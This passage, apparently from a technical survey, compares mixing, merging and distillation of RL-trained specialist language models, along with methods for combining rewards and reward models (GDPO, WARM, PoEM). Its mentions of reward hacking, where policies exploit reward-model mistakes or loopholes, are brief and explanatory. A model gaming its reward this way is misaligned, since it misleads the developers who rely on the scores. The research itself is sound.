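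Mixing and merging both did well on mathematics but got worse at instruction following. On the larger model, mixing scored 6.5 and 7.3 points higher than the mathematics specialist on the two AIME sets. It used only about 25,800 mathematics prompts, compared with the specialist's 38,400, so training on the other domains must have helped.

### What the task vectors show

To see which domains help each other, Wu and colleagues tested every specialist on every benchmark. Mathematics training raised the smaller model's science score from 57.2 to 61.8, almost as much as science training did. But instruction-following training lowered the same model's tool-use score by 9.8 points.

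They then compared the specialists' task vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a middle layer, mathematics and science had a similarity of 0.022 on the smaller model and 0.051 on the larger one. Mathematics and coding had a similarity of about 0.01 on both models. No pair involving instruction following or tool use had a similarity above 0.0023 in absolute value.

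Even the highest of these values corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees. But two random directions in a layer with about 100 million weights typically have a similarity of around 0.0001, so the link between mathematics and science is real. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on related domains moves the weights in more similar directions, and that this similarity determines how much of each specialist's gain survives merging.

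The geometry accounts well for instruction following. Their merge adds 0.6 times each task vector, and the share of specialist $i$'s update that remains along its own direction is

$$\frac{\langle 0.6\sum_j \tau_j,\; \tau_i\rangle}{\|\tau_i\|^2} = 0.6\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(\tau_i,\tau_j)\,\frac{\|\tau_j\|}{\|\tau_i\|}\Big)$$

With perpendicular task vectors this is exactly 0.6, and the merged models kept 57% and 66% of the IFBench gain.

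This explanation fits mathematics less well. If the task vectors have similar lengths, mathematics' similarity of 0.05 with science and 0.01 with coding raises the retained share only from 0.60 to about 0.64, yet the merged models beat the mathematics specialists. The science and coding updates probably improve mathematical answers by changing the model in other directions. Perpendicular updates also do not guarantee that two attributes are separable. The instruction-following and tool-use task vectors were almost perpendicular, but training on instruction following still damaged tool use. In the merged model, the tool-use specialist's update more than made up for the damage.

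Wang, Long and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in each domain changed roughly 30% of a model's weights by more than a tiny amount. For any two domains, the weights changed by both made up 45–48% of those changed by either, compared with 18% if the changed weights were chosen at random. Mathematics overlapped with instruction following as much as with coding, so the location of the changes doesn't distinguish related domains from unrelated ones, though their direction does, as in Wu and colleagues' results.

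Plain averaging shrinks each update much further, here to about a fifth. Wu and colleagues' averaged models scored 58.7 and 43.9, less than two points above the originals. As the coefficient rose from 0.3 to 1.0 on the larger model, accuracy improved, but the average answer grew from 2,042 tokens to 7,334. At 1.0, about two thirds of the answers contained a written-out reasoning trace, although thinking mode was off.

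### Costs

The studies used different hardware and training lengths, so only the ratios of their GPU-hours are comparable. The figures for merging and distillation include training the specialists.

| GPU-hours (relative to training all specialists) | Wu and colleagues, 4B | Wu and colleagues, 8B | Wang, Long and colleagues, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five specialists | 5,220 | 4,670 | 15,779 |
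| Mixing | 3,042 (0.58) | 3,138 (0.67) | 10,051 (0.64) |
| Merging | 5,220 (1.00) | 4,670 (1.00) | 15,779 (1.00) |
| Distillation | 5,960 (1.14) | 5,569 (1.19) | 17,230 (1.09) |

Mixing takes the least compute to produce one model when no specialists have been trained yet. If the specialists already exist, merging them takes minutes, and distilling them takes less than a fifth of the compute used to train them.

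The comparison also depends on whether the model will be changed later. Wu and colleagues' smaller instruction-following specialist took 412 GPU-hours to train. To replace only that specialist, a developer would need about 412 GPU-hours in total if merging again, about 1,150 if distilling again, and 3,042 if repeating the mixed run. Continuing the existing mixed run might take less compute, but neither study tests that.

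### A study in which mixing lost nothing

Wang, Long and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no chat training, and fine-tuned it on 14 million example answers. They then trained five specialists for 400 steps each and a mixed model for 1,000 steps.

Their mixed model averaged 61.2 across nine benchmarks and the distilled one 61.6. Merging by plain averaging scored only 53.7, while the better merging rules, including TIES, scored about 61. Distillation therefore scored roughly half a point higher than a good merge but took another 1,452 GPU-hours. The 58.3% figure in their summary compares the GPU-hours for mixing with the total for distillation. Ma and colleagues also found that plain averaging did poorly when they merged three specialists. On a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the specialists score 1, averaging scored 0.33 and adding the task vectors scored 0.86.

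Wang, Long and colleagues also compared mixing with merging at what they call a similar budget. They merged specialists trained for only 200 steps each, or 1,000 in total, the same number as the mixed model. The mixed model scored 4.15 points higher, but it used 10,051 GPU-hours, while halving the specialists' training should have reduced theirs to about 7,900. The result still favours mixing, though the gap would probably be smaller with equal computation.

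The averages combine gains on some problems with losses on others. In the published scores for the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the mixed model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12, worse on 9 and the same on 9. Its average was about 3 points higher, but that lead came entirely from three problems. On the other 27, its average was slightly lower. A different set of 30 problems could easily have reversed the result.

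Mixing also damaged the model's ability to judge whether its own reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer, which the benchmarks don't measure. The fine-tuned starting model scored 83.3% on average at this task, the merged model 82.3%, the distilled model 81.0% and the mixed model only 58.1%. On IFEval, another test of following instructions, about 93% of the mixed model's answers were correct, but it scored 27.5% at judging its own reasoning, so it must have rejected most of its correct answers.

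Some of this drop may come from the test format, since the researchers counted any response without a readable verdict as a rejection and used only one wording of the prompt. But the other models did much better on the same test. This may be interference that a comparison of final answers misses.

### Why instruction following suffered in only one study

Wang, Long and colleagues' mixed model scored 61.2 on IFBench, against 59.5 for the specialist. They scored only one answer to each of roughly 300 prompts, so the difference is well within the noise. A loss as large as the 9.2 points that Wu and colleagues found with their smaller model would probably still have shown up. The mixed model also beat the specialist on IFEval, 93.5 to 90.9, whereas Wu and colleagues' mixed models trailed their specialists on that benchmark by 3.9 and 5.0 points.

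Wu and colleagues copied their data proportions from the other study, so different proportions don't explain the discrepancy. Ma and colleagues made a third comparison, using a 30-billion-parameter model across mathematics, instruction following and software engineering.

| | Wu and colleagues | Wang, Long and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Finished chat models | Base model after fine-tuning | Base model after fine-tuning |
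| Instruction following in the mixture | 19% | 19% | 35% |
| Instruction-following data seen, relative to the specialist | 51% | 47% | About the same |
| Learning rate of the mixed run | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Share of the specialist's IFBench gain kept | 51% (4B), 71% (8B) | 108% | 90% |

The first two studies used nearly the same share of instruction-following prompts, and their mixed models trained on nearly the same amount of data relative to the specialist. These proportions alone can't explain why their results differ.

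Training length is a more likely cause. Wang, Long and colleagues' mixed run had more steps and twice the learning rate of Wu and colleagues' run, so steps multiplied by learning rate, a crude measure of total training, was 2.5 times as large. Wang, Long and colleagues also trained their specialists longer, but a specialist improves more slowly as it nears its best score, which gives a mixed model time to catch up. Wu and colleagues' training curves support this. Their mixed model kept pace with the specialist at the same number of instruction-following prompts, and it was still closing the gap late in training. Ma and colleagues' mixed model saw about as much instruction-following data as the specialist and kept 90% of the gain.

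One result fits this explanation less well. On the larger of Wu and colleagues' models, mixing gained only 0.6 points on IFEval, while the specialist gained 5.6. If the mixed model were just half as far along, it should have gained more.

The starting model probably matters too. Instruction-following training raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.0 to 67.8 in Wang, Long and colleagues' study, but hardly changed the mathematics scores in the other study. Reinforcement learning in any domain can teach general habits, such as finishing an answer properly, and a recently fine-tuned model may still have room to improve on these. A finished chat model has already had that training. This would explain why domains helped each other more in Wang, Long and colleagues' experiments, although none of their other specialists improved IFBench by more than about 2 points.

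No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The simplest test would be to continue Wu and colleagues' mixed run until the model had trained on as many instruction-following prompts as the specialist. If the gap closed, the main cause would be too little training, and a developer could fix it by training longer or raising that domain's share. That remedy may not work for every pair of domains. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of mathematics and chat consistently did worse than the best specialist in each domain. A larger share of mathematics data improved mathematics performance, but changing the proportions did not remove the interference.

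### Whether the student can beat its teachers

Wu and colleagues found that their distilled models averaged 0.6 points below the teachers at both sizes. They argue that the teachers' performance is a natural limit, because the loss only trains the student to match the teachers.

The limit isn't strict. Wang, Long and colleagues' distilled student averaged 61.6, compared with 60.2 for the specialists on their own domains. It beat the relevant specialist on six of nine benchmarks, including both AIME sets. On mathematics prompts, the loss trains the student to match only the mathematics teacher, but training on the science and instruction-following teachers updates the same weights. In that study, training in each of the other domains improved mathematics performance, so the student could gain mathematical ability that the mathematics teacher lacked.

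A developer can also deliberately train the student to go further than its teachers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, train the student towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}\pi_k^{\lambda}$, the same combination that Liu and colleagues used to strengthen a trained model. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary distillation, and $\lambda > 1$ exaggerates the changes that training made to the teacher.

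With one mathematics teacher and one coding teacher, a student trained by ordinary distillation scored 46.4 in mathematics and 60.6 in coding, while the teachers scored 46.0 and 61.2 in their own subjects. With $\lambda = 1.25$, the student beat both teachers, scoring 47.7 and 62.0. The gains are small, and the researchers had chosen 1.25 from earlier results on the same benchmarks. The student also wrote longer answers, and in tests with a single teacher, $\lambda = 1.5$ could make training unstable.

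A model can beat its teacher's average score without solving new kinds of problem. Wu and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per AIME problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. With one sample, the smaller trained models beat the original by 4.5 to 6.9 points, but with 32, none of the fused models was distinguishable from it. Training had mostly made correct answers more likely, as the formula for the best policy suggests. That formula reweights answers the reference model can already produce. But 60 problems are too few to rule out a small increase in what the models can solve.

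The fused models also scored no lower than the original on two tests outside the training domains, one of factual recall and one of reasoning over long documents.

### Specialists that have moved further away

All the specialists in these comparisons were trained by reinforcement learning from a shared starting model. Reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than extensive fine-tuning on example answers does. *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of specialist together. Distillation raised the student's IFBench score from 24.9 to 56.9, close to the 59.4 of a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. On tool use, where the teacher had learned from example answers, the student's score rose only from 5.3 to 7.9, compared with the teacher's 66.7.

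This is probably because the teacher gives feedback only on text the student writes. If the student never starts a task the way the teacher would, it gets little useful guidance on how to continue. Ma and colleagues saw a related failure when they replaced their mathematics teacher with a much stronger model that had not been trained from the shared starting point. The student's AIME 2026 score fell from 65.3 to 51.6.

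Merging can bring the student close enough for distillation to work. Kim and colleagues started the student from an average of the teachers and, during distillation, repeatedly added task vectors for the domains that lagged. The student recovered an average of 87% of the teachers' gains across five domains, up from 43%.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, worked with six specialists trained by large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Ordinary distillation recovered 30% of the specialists' average gain, the best merging rule recovered 42%, and the researchers' own method recovered 97%. Their method starts from a merged model, selects prompts that the specialist can solve and the student can't, and gives each teacher equal weight in the loss. When they averaged over all tokens instead, which gave more weight to domains with long answers, recovery after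 the main training stage fell from 91% to 61%.

The two studies show that the good results for merging and distillation depend on how the developer made the specialists. They don't show that mixing would have done better, because neither includes a model trained by reinforcement learning on mixed data.

### One domain and one checker per prompt

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Wang, Long and colleagues, every training prompt belongs to one domain and has one checker. The results therefore may not carry over to cases where several rewards apply to the same answer and can conflict directly.

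The closest case is the instruction-following checker that Wang, Long and colleagues used. When a prompt contains several instructions, the answer earns a reward only if it follows all of them. This rule combines the requirements before training starts, so the experiment doesn't compare ways of combining them. Neither study tests, for example, whether a model can solve a competition problem correctly while keeping the solution clear and under 200 words.

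## Experiments on combining reward scores and reward models

Score fusion and reward-model merging both give the policy a single number to train on. With either method, the balance between attributes can be quite different from what the developer intended.

### Why the scale of each score matters

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses two rewards to train models to call software tools. The format reward is 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3. If the two are simply added, correctness can change the total by up to six points and format by only one, even though nobody chose that weighting.

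GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a reward's influence depends on how much it varies among those answers. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and three rewards. One reward has a standard deviation nine times that of each of the others, and its variance is 91% of the variance of the sum, so the other two have little influence on which answers GRPO favours.

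### What each formula rewards

Suppose accuracy and clarity each have a score from 0 to 1. Answer A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on clarity, B scores 0.7 and 0.45, and C scores 0.5 and 0.6. The choice of formula decides which answer is best:

| Formula | A | B | C | Best answer | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.10 | A | Gaining points wherever they are easiest to gain |
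| Product | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 | B | Doing fairly well on both |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | C | Improving the weaker attribute |
| Accuracy, if clarity is at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | B | Being clear enough, then as accurate as possible |
| Accuracy, plus clarity if accuracy is at least 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | A | Getting the answer right before working on clarity |
| Sum of ranks | 4 | 4 | 4 | None | Beating the other answers, by any margin |

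In the sum, a high score on one attribute can offset a low score on another, by an amount that depends on each score's scale. If the clarity score ran from 0 to 10 instead, C would have the highest sum.

The product avoids this problem, because multiplying every clarity score by ten multiplies all three products by ten, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that out. But the scores must not be negative, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one and reward an answer that is bad on both attributes. Reward models often produce negative scores, so the developer has to transform them first. The product is also zero for any answer that scores zero on any attribute. Hu and colleagues use this property in their coding reward, which multiplies the results of all the tests so that a program earns the correctness reward only if it passes every one.

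Researchers use the minimum mostly to combine several reward models of the same preference, where the lowest score is a cautious estimate. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a method that trains a reward model with several outputs and uses the smallest during PPO. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) includes three combination rules among its baselines: the mean of five reward models, the worst score, and a mean that allows for uncertainty. These rules treat disagreement between scores as a sign of error. That makes less sense when the scores measure different attributes, because an answer can score much higher on accuracy than on clarity without either score being wrong.

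A threshold sets a priority directly. In the fourth row of the table, clarity above 0.4 adds no reward, so C gains nothing from being clearer than B. The fifth row reverses the priority, so clarity counts only for answers that are already accurate.

Ranking answers discards the size of the differences between their reward scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces the reward with the answer's rank among the answers to the same prompt. The rationale is that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is more trustworthy than the gaps between them. Ranking each attribute separately would also put all the attributes on the same scale, but a dangerous error and a trivial one could then lower an answer's rank by the same amount.

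### GDPO: normalising each reward before adding

GDPO keeps the weighted sum but normalises each reward within the group first:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

It then normalises the results across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without this last step.

They illustrate the difference with the two groups below, each with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. In both groups, the first answer satisfies neither reward. The second answer satisfies one reward in the first group and both rewards in the second group.

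| | Totals 0 and 1 | Totals 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the totals | 0.5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the totals | 0.7071 | 1.4142 |
| GRPO advantages | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| GDPO advantages, before the batch step | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −1.4142 and 1.4142 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. GRPO gives both groups the same training signal because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between an answer leading by one point and leading by two. With GDPO, each reward that separates the answers contributes 0.7071, so satisfying both rewards counts twice as much as satisfying one.

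GDPO doesn't recover every distinction between answers with equal total rewards. If one reward scores three answers 1, 1, 0 and the other scores them 0, 0, 1, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel out when weighted equally. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO gives a useful signal in this case, but it does so only if the developer gives one reward more weight.

Normalising also changes the weights from one group to the next, because dividing by the standard deviation gives reward $k$ an effective weight of $w_k/\text{std}(r_k)$. If one answer in eight satisfies the format reward and four in eight satisfy the correctness reward, satisfying the format reward raises an answer's advantage about 1.5 times as much as satisfying the correctness reward. This can help a model learn a rare skill, but it can also magnify noise. Clarity scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 normalise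 to the same values as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small spread makes GRPO's updates noisier. GDPO divides every reward this way, whereas in a plain sum the 0.01 difference in clarity would stay small relative to a large difference on another reward.

### How much GDPO helps

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 tool-calling examples, using the format and correctness rewards. They ran each method five times for 100 steps and averaged the results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

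| Model | Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO scored higher on accuracy and format at both model sizes, but its lead in accuracy was less than 3 points, and its lead in format on the larger model was only 0.6 points.

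The GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation also distinguishes a lead of one from a lead of two, yet it never learned the format. When all the answers to a prompt are equally correct, ordinary GRPO scales up the remaining difference in format to match the differences on other prompts. Without the division, the format difference stays small compared with the correctness differences on other prompts, which is probably why the variant failed. This suggests that GDPO helps more by balancing the scales of the rewards than by preserving additional distinctions between answers.

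GDPO helps less in some other settings. Hu and colleagues trained coding models with seven rewards, all between 0 and 1. GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's on models with up to 3 billion parameters and 1.6 points higher on a 7-billion-parameter model. GDPO also gets no signal from a reward when every answer in a group scores the same on it, which is common for rewards that models rarely earn. In a similar tool-calling setup, Wang and colleagues found that the smallest model trained with GDPO and equal weights produced the correct format only 8.8% of the time.

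Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, beat GRPO's average pass rate by 0.8 to 4.2 points. It keeps the weighted sum and changes only the number that GRPO divides by, which it computes from the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances. Every answer in a group has the same divisor, so the change affects how much influence each prompt's group has relative to the others, but not the balance between rewards within a group. Better normalisation can therefore improve training without rebalancing the rewards.

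### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. Short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell.

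Lowering the weight on length did not work reliably. On a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

Liu and colleagues therefore tried a gate, which gives the length point only to correct answers. In the plain sum, a short wrong answer earns one point, the same as a long correct one. With the gate, it earns nothing. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME 2024 and its average accuracy across five mathematics tests.

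| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Switching to GDPO or adding the gate each raised AIME accuracy by about 3 points, and doing both raised it by 7.5. The AIME set is small, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the combination also had the best average. It also produced more long answers, because a wrong answer loses no reward for being longer. With the gate in place, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of long answers, as expected.

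*What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to gate secondary rewards behind correctness instead of normalising them alongside it. The advice rests on logs of four GDPO variants, none of which beat a gated reward. One variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against GDPO itself. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that normalisation and gating work well together.

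### Unequal weights for process diagrams

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether giving an attribute more weight improves that attribute. The models generated diagrams of business processes from written descriptions, and automatic checks gave each diagram three scores between 0 and 1. The first measures whether the diagram follows the rules of the notation, the second whether it is simple enough to read easily, and the third how closely it matches a reference diagram. An invalid diagram received −1.

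The experiments used a method related to GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B models that had already been fine-tuned on example diagrams. One reward weighted the three scores equally. Three other rewards each put 60% of the weight on one score and 20% on each of the remaining two. Each quality score below is an average over the valid diagrams.

| Model and emphasis | Rules | Readability | Match | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
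|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama, equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama, rules | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama, readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama, match | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen, equal weights | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen, rules | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen, readability | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
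| Qwen, match | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

On Llama, every unequal weighting lowered all three scores, including the one it emphasised. Eight of the nine differences were statistically significant. Emphasising the rules lowered rule-following the most, because the model came to produce similar, poor diagrams whatever the description.

Qwen was easier to steer. Emphasising readability raised the readability score from 0.923 to 0.946 but worsened compliance with the rules. However, all three emphases improved readability, and emphasising the match with the reference made that match worse. Rombach and colleagues suggest that producing simpler diagrams is the easiest way for a model to increase its reward.

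The Llama result is a failure of training and doesn't show that the weighted rewards were bad goals. The policy trained with the weights that emphasise rules scores $0.6 \times 0.662 + 0.2 \times 0.884 + 0.2 \times 0.551 = 0.68$ under those weights. The policy trained with equal weights scores 0.86 on the same measure, so training missed a better policy for the weighted reward. Rombach and colleagues' explanation is that when one score dominates the reward and the four sampled diagrams hardly differ on it, comparing them gives mostly noise.

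Chance differences between training runs may also explain part of the result. Rombach and colleagues implemented the equal-weight reward in two mathematically equivalent versions. The two Llama runs scored 0.926 and 0.869 on the rules. Without fine-tuning on example diagrams, they scored 0.664 and 0.839, with 88 and 39 valid diagrams. Giving the match more weight, also without fine-tuning, beat the first equal-weight run on all three scores. The significance tests account for differences between test descriptions but not between training runs. The study is therefore good evidence that weights can be an unreliable way to steer a model, but weaker evidence that equal weights are best.

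Even the penalty for invalid diagrams affected the balance. When Rombach and colleagues changed it from −1 to 0, Qwen produced almost the same simple structure for every description. Its readability score rose to 0.964, but the average of its three scores fell from 0.79 to 0.75. The change made no significant difference to Llama.

### Averaging reward models of one preference

Reward-model merging began as a way to make one preference signal more reliable. A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes and earn high scores for poor answers, a problem called reward hacking. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) reduced reward hacking by training several reward models on the same preferences and averaging their weights. The models started from the same pre-trained network but were trained with different data orders and slightly different settings, so they made different mistakes.

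The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, and a large language model chose the better summary in each training pair. A policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Averaging more models delayed reward hacking, but averaging ten did not give a higher peak than averaging six. The language model that labeled the training pairs also judged the comparisons, so the win rate shows closer agreement with that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

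Ramé and colleagues then reversed a quarter of the training labels. The merged model fitted fewer of the reversed labels than an average of the separate models' scores did, and it was more accurate on new kinds of summary. They explain this with a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer detects features of an answer and the second turns them into a score. If a fraction $p$ of the runs learn to use a feature, averaging the scores gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$. Merging averages both layers, which makes the weight proportional to $p^2$ and so suppresses features that few runs learn. A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps a weight of 0.81, while one that 20% learn keeps 0.04.

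*DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) merged a general reward model with a language model fine-tuned for mathematics, to add knowledge without adding a second preference. The mathematics model got 35% of the weight, and the merged model kept the reward model's scoring layer. On RewardBench, a test for reward models, accuracy at choosing the better mathematics answer rose from 68.2% to 85.2%, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. When the merged model was used to pick the best of 16 answers to school mathematics problems, 40.5% of its picks were correct, up from 35.3%. *DogeRM* did not test the merged model in reinforcement learning, where a policy would have had more opportunity to exploit its mistakes.

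### Merging reward models of different attributes

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained and merged three reward models that score different aspects of Chinese legal answers. The Style model scores the legal language, the Element model scores whether the answer includes the relevant people, facts, laws and decisions, and the Chain model scores the reasoning that connects them. All three started from Qwen3-8B, and Cai and colleagues merged them by adding their task vectors to it in full.

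The Style test measures how often the reward model prefers the genuine legal text to a generated one. For Element and Chain, the reward model picks one of five answers, and the score measures the quality of that answer. The table compares the Style results with random choice, and the Element and Chain results with the average of the five answers.

| Dimension | Without a reward model | Separate reward model | Merged reward model | Share of the gain kept |
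|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 50.0 | 81.8 | 69.8 | 62% |
| Element | 49.6 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 97% |
| Chain | 45.4 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 28% |

Merging kept nearly all of the benefit for Element but lost most of it for Chain, even though Chain's score fell by less than 4 points. Skywork-Qwen, a general reward model trained on much more data, beat the merged model on all three dimensions.

Cai and colleagues had reason to expect less interference because the task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03. But as with the instruction-following and tool-use specialists, nearly perpendicular vectors did not guarantee less interference.

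Averaging works well in WARM because all the reward models are trained to learn the same ranking. Where their rankings differ, at least one is wrong, so averaging out the differences usually helps. When the rankings of a style model and a reasoning model differ, both may be right, so the merged model needs to preserve what each has learned.

Ramé and colleagues' simplified network shows how merging can lose that information. Suppose three reward models each rely on one feature of their own and one that all three share. Averaging their scores gives the shared feature three times the weight of each separate feature. Averaging their parameters gives it nine times the weight, because the imbalance occurs in both layers. Adding the task vectors in full, as Cai and colleagues did, increases every feature's weight but leaves the ratio at nine to one. A merged reward model may therefore favour general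 signs of quality over the particular qualities the developer trained it to judge.

Merging reward models also takes away the developer's direct control over the balance between rewards. With score fusion, the developer can normalise each score and choose its weight. A merged network produces only the final score, and the coefficients on the task vectors affect that score in ways that are hard to predict. Cai and colleagues set every coefficient to one, so tuning them might have preserved more of Style and Chain.

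Merging may not cause the whole loss, however. A single score that covers three dimensions will sometimes favor an answer with worse style but better reasoning, which counts as an error on the Style test. Adding the three models' scores would have the same effect, so comparing the merged model with the summed scores would separate the loss due to merging from the loss due to using a single score. Cai and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also trained policies only with the separate reward models, so their results don't show how training with the merged model would affect a policy. Li and colleagues did train a policy on merged attribute models in their clinical test, but they didn't measure how well the merged model judged each attribute.

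## Experiments that train one policy per reward and then combine them

Under ideal training, a product of single-reward policies is the same as one policy trained on the sum of the rewards. Training a separate policy for each reward should therefore help only where joint training falls short of its optimum. Experiments in which several rewards score the same answer mostly fit this prediction. The largest gains involve a reward that joint training failed to learn, and most other gains are small.

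### How closely a product matches joint training

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) report the most direct test. They trained one policy per reward, added the policies' weighted logits, and compared the result with a policy trained on the combined reward. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

One pair of rewards scored mathematics answers for correctness and for brevity. Across three weightings, the combined specialists came within 1.3 percentage points of the jointly trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single specialist differed from the joint policy by as much as 10 points in accuracy or 88 tokens in length.

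A larger test used 32 combinations of between 2 and 16 simple rewards, such as formality and readability. With GRPO specialists, the product's reward gain typically differed from that of joint training by 19%. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the joint run for nine of the combinations. The repeat had the same median error as the product, although it was closer to the original run on six of the nine. The product therefore predicted the result of joint training nearly as well as a second joint run did.

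DPO specialists reached a similar reward, with a median error of 21%, but didn't behave like the jointly trained policy. Their product was closer than the untrained reference model to that policy, measured by KL divergence, in only 13 of 32 cases, while the GRPO products were closer in all 32.

Both sets of products needed an adjustment. GRPO and DPO are largely insensitive to the scale of a reward, so a jointly trained policy moves about as far from the reference as a single specialist. But averaging specialists that change different things makes each change smaller. With four equally weighted specialists whose changes are unrelated and equally large, the average change is half the size of each one, so the developer has to double it to match the jointly trained policy.

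The experiments also address the theoretical concern that adding logits one token at a time leaves out the correction factor $V$. Hamidieh and colleagues approximated the correct whole-answer product for three combinations by reweighting sampled answers. In all six settings, this approximation was further from the jointly trained policy than the token-by-token version was. The answers had at most 96 tokens, so leaving out $V$ could still matter for long reasoning.

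### Predicting the result of training on a new reward

PoEM's main purpose is to predict what training on a new reward would do, using policies that already exist. The method scores sampled answers with the new reward, subtracts each prompt's average, and finds the weights $\alpha_k$ that best fit

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) \approx \beta \sum_k \alpha_k \log\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

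with the right-hand side centred in the same way. The weights then go into the product. About 100 prompts with four answers each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323 prompts.

The fit also produces a warning sign. Coverage is the share of the new reward's variation that the fit explains on prompts it hasn't seen. The researchers left out each specialist in turn, predicted it from the others, and compared rewards with higher and lower coverage:

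| Specialists | Median share of the gain predicted, higher coverage | Lower coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 simple text rewards, GRPO | 55% | 22% |
| The same rewards, DPO | 69% | 29% |
| 10 reward models, PPO | 60% | 43% |

Existing policies can therefore give a rough preview of training on a new reward, but they usually miss a large part of the gain. The best prediction was for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using specialists trained on five smaller reward models from the same family. The product of these specialists matched the reward from direct training and was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. This case was favourable because all the reward models had learned from the same preference data. With nine specialists trained on other groups' reward models, the product recovered 60% of the gain, less than the 70% recovered by picking the best of 16 answers from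 the reference model.

Prediction works partly because different rewards change a policy in overlapping ways. The 20 GRPO specialists had almost perpendicular weight updates, but their effects on answer probabilities varied in only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. This is further evidence that perpendicular task vectors don't guarantee separable effects.

A coverage score can be misleadingly high when the new reward has a rare loophole that none of the sampled answers exploits but that real training would find.

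### SMOPD and the reward that joint training missed

Joint training has trouble with rewards that a model rarely earns, because neither GRPO nor GDPO learns from a reward when all the answers in a group get the same score on it. If each of eight answers earns a yes-or-no reward with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. At a 1% success rate, about 8% of groups contain both.

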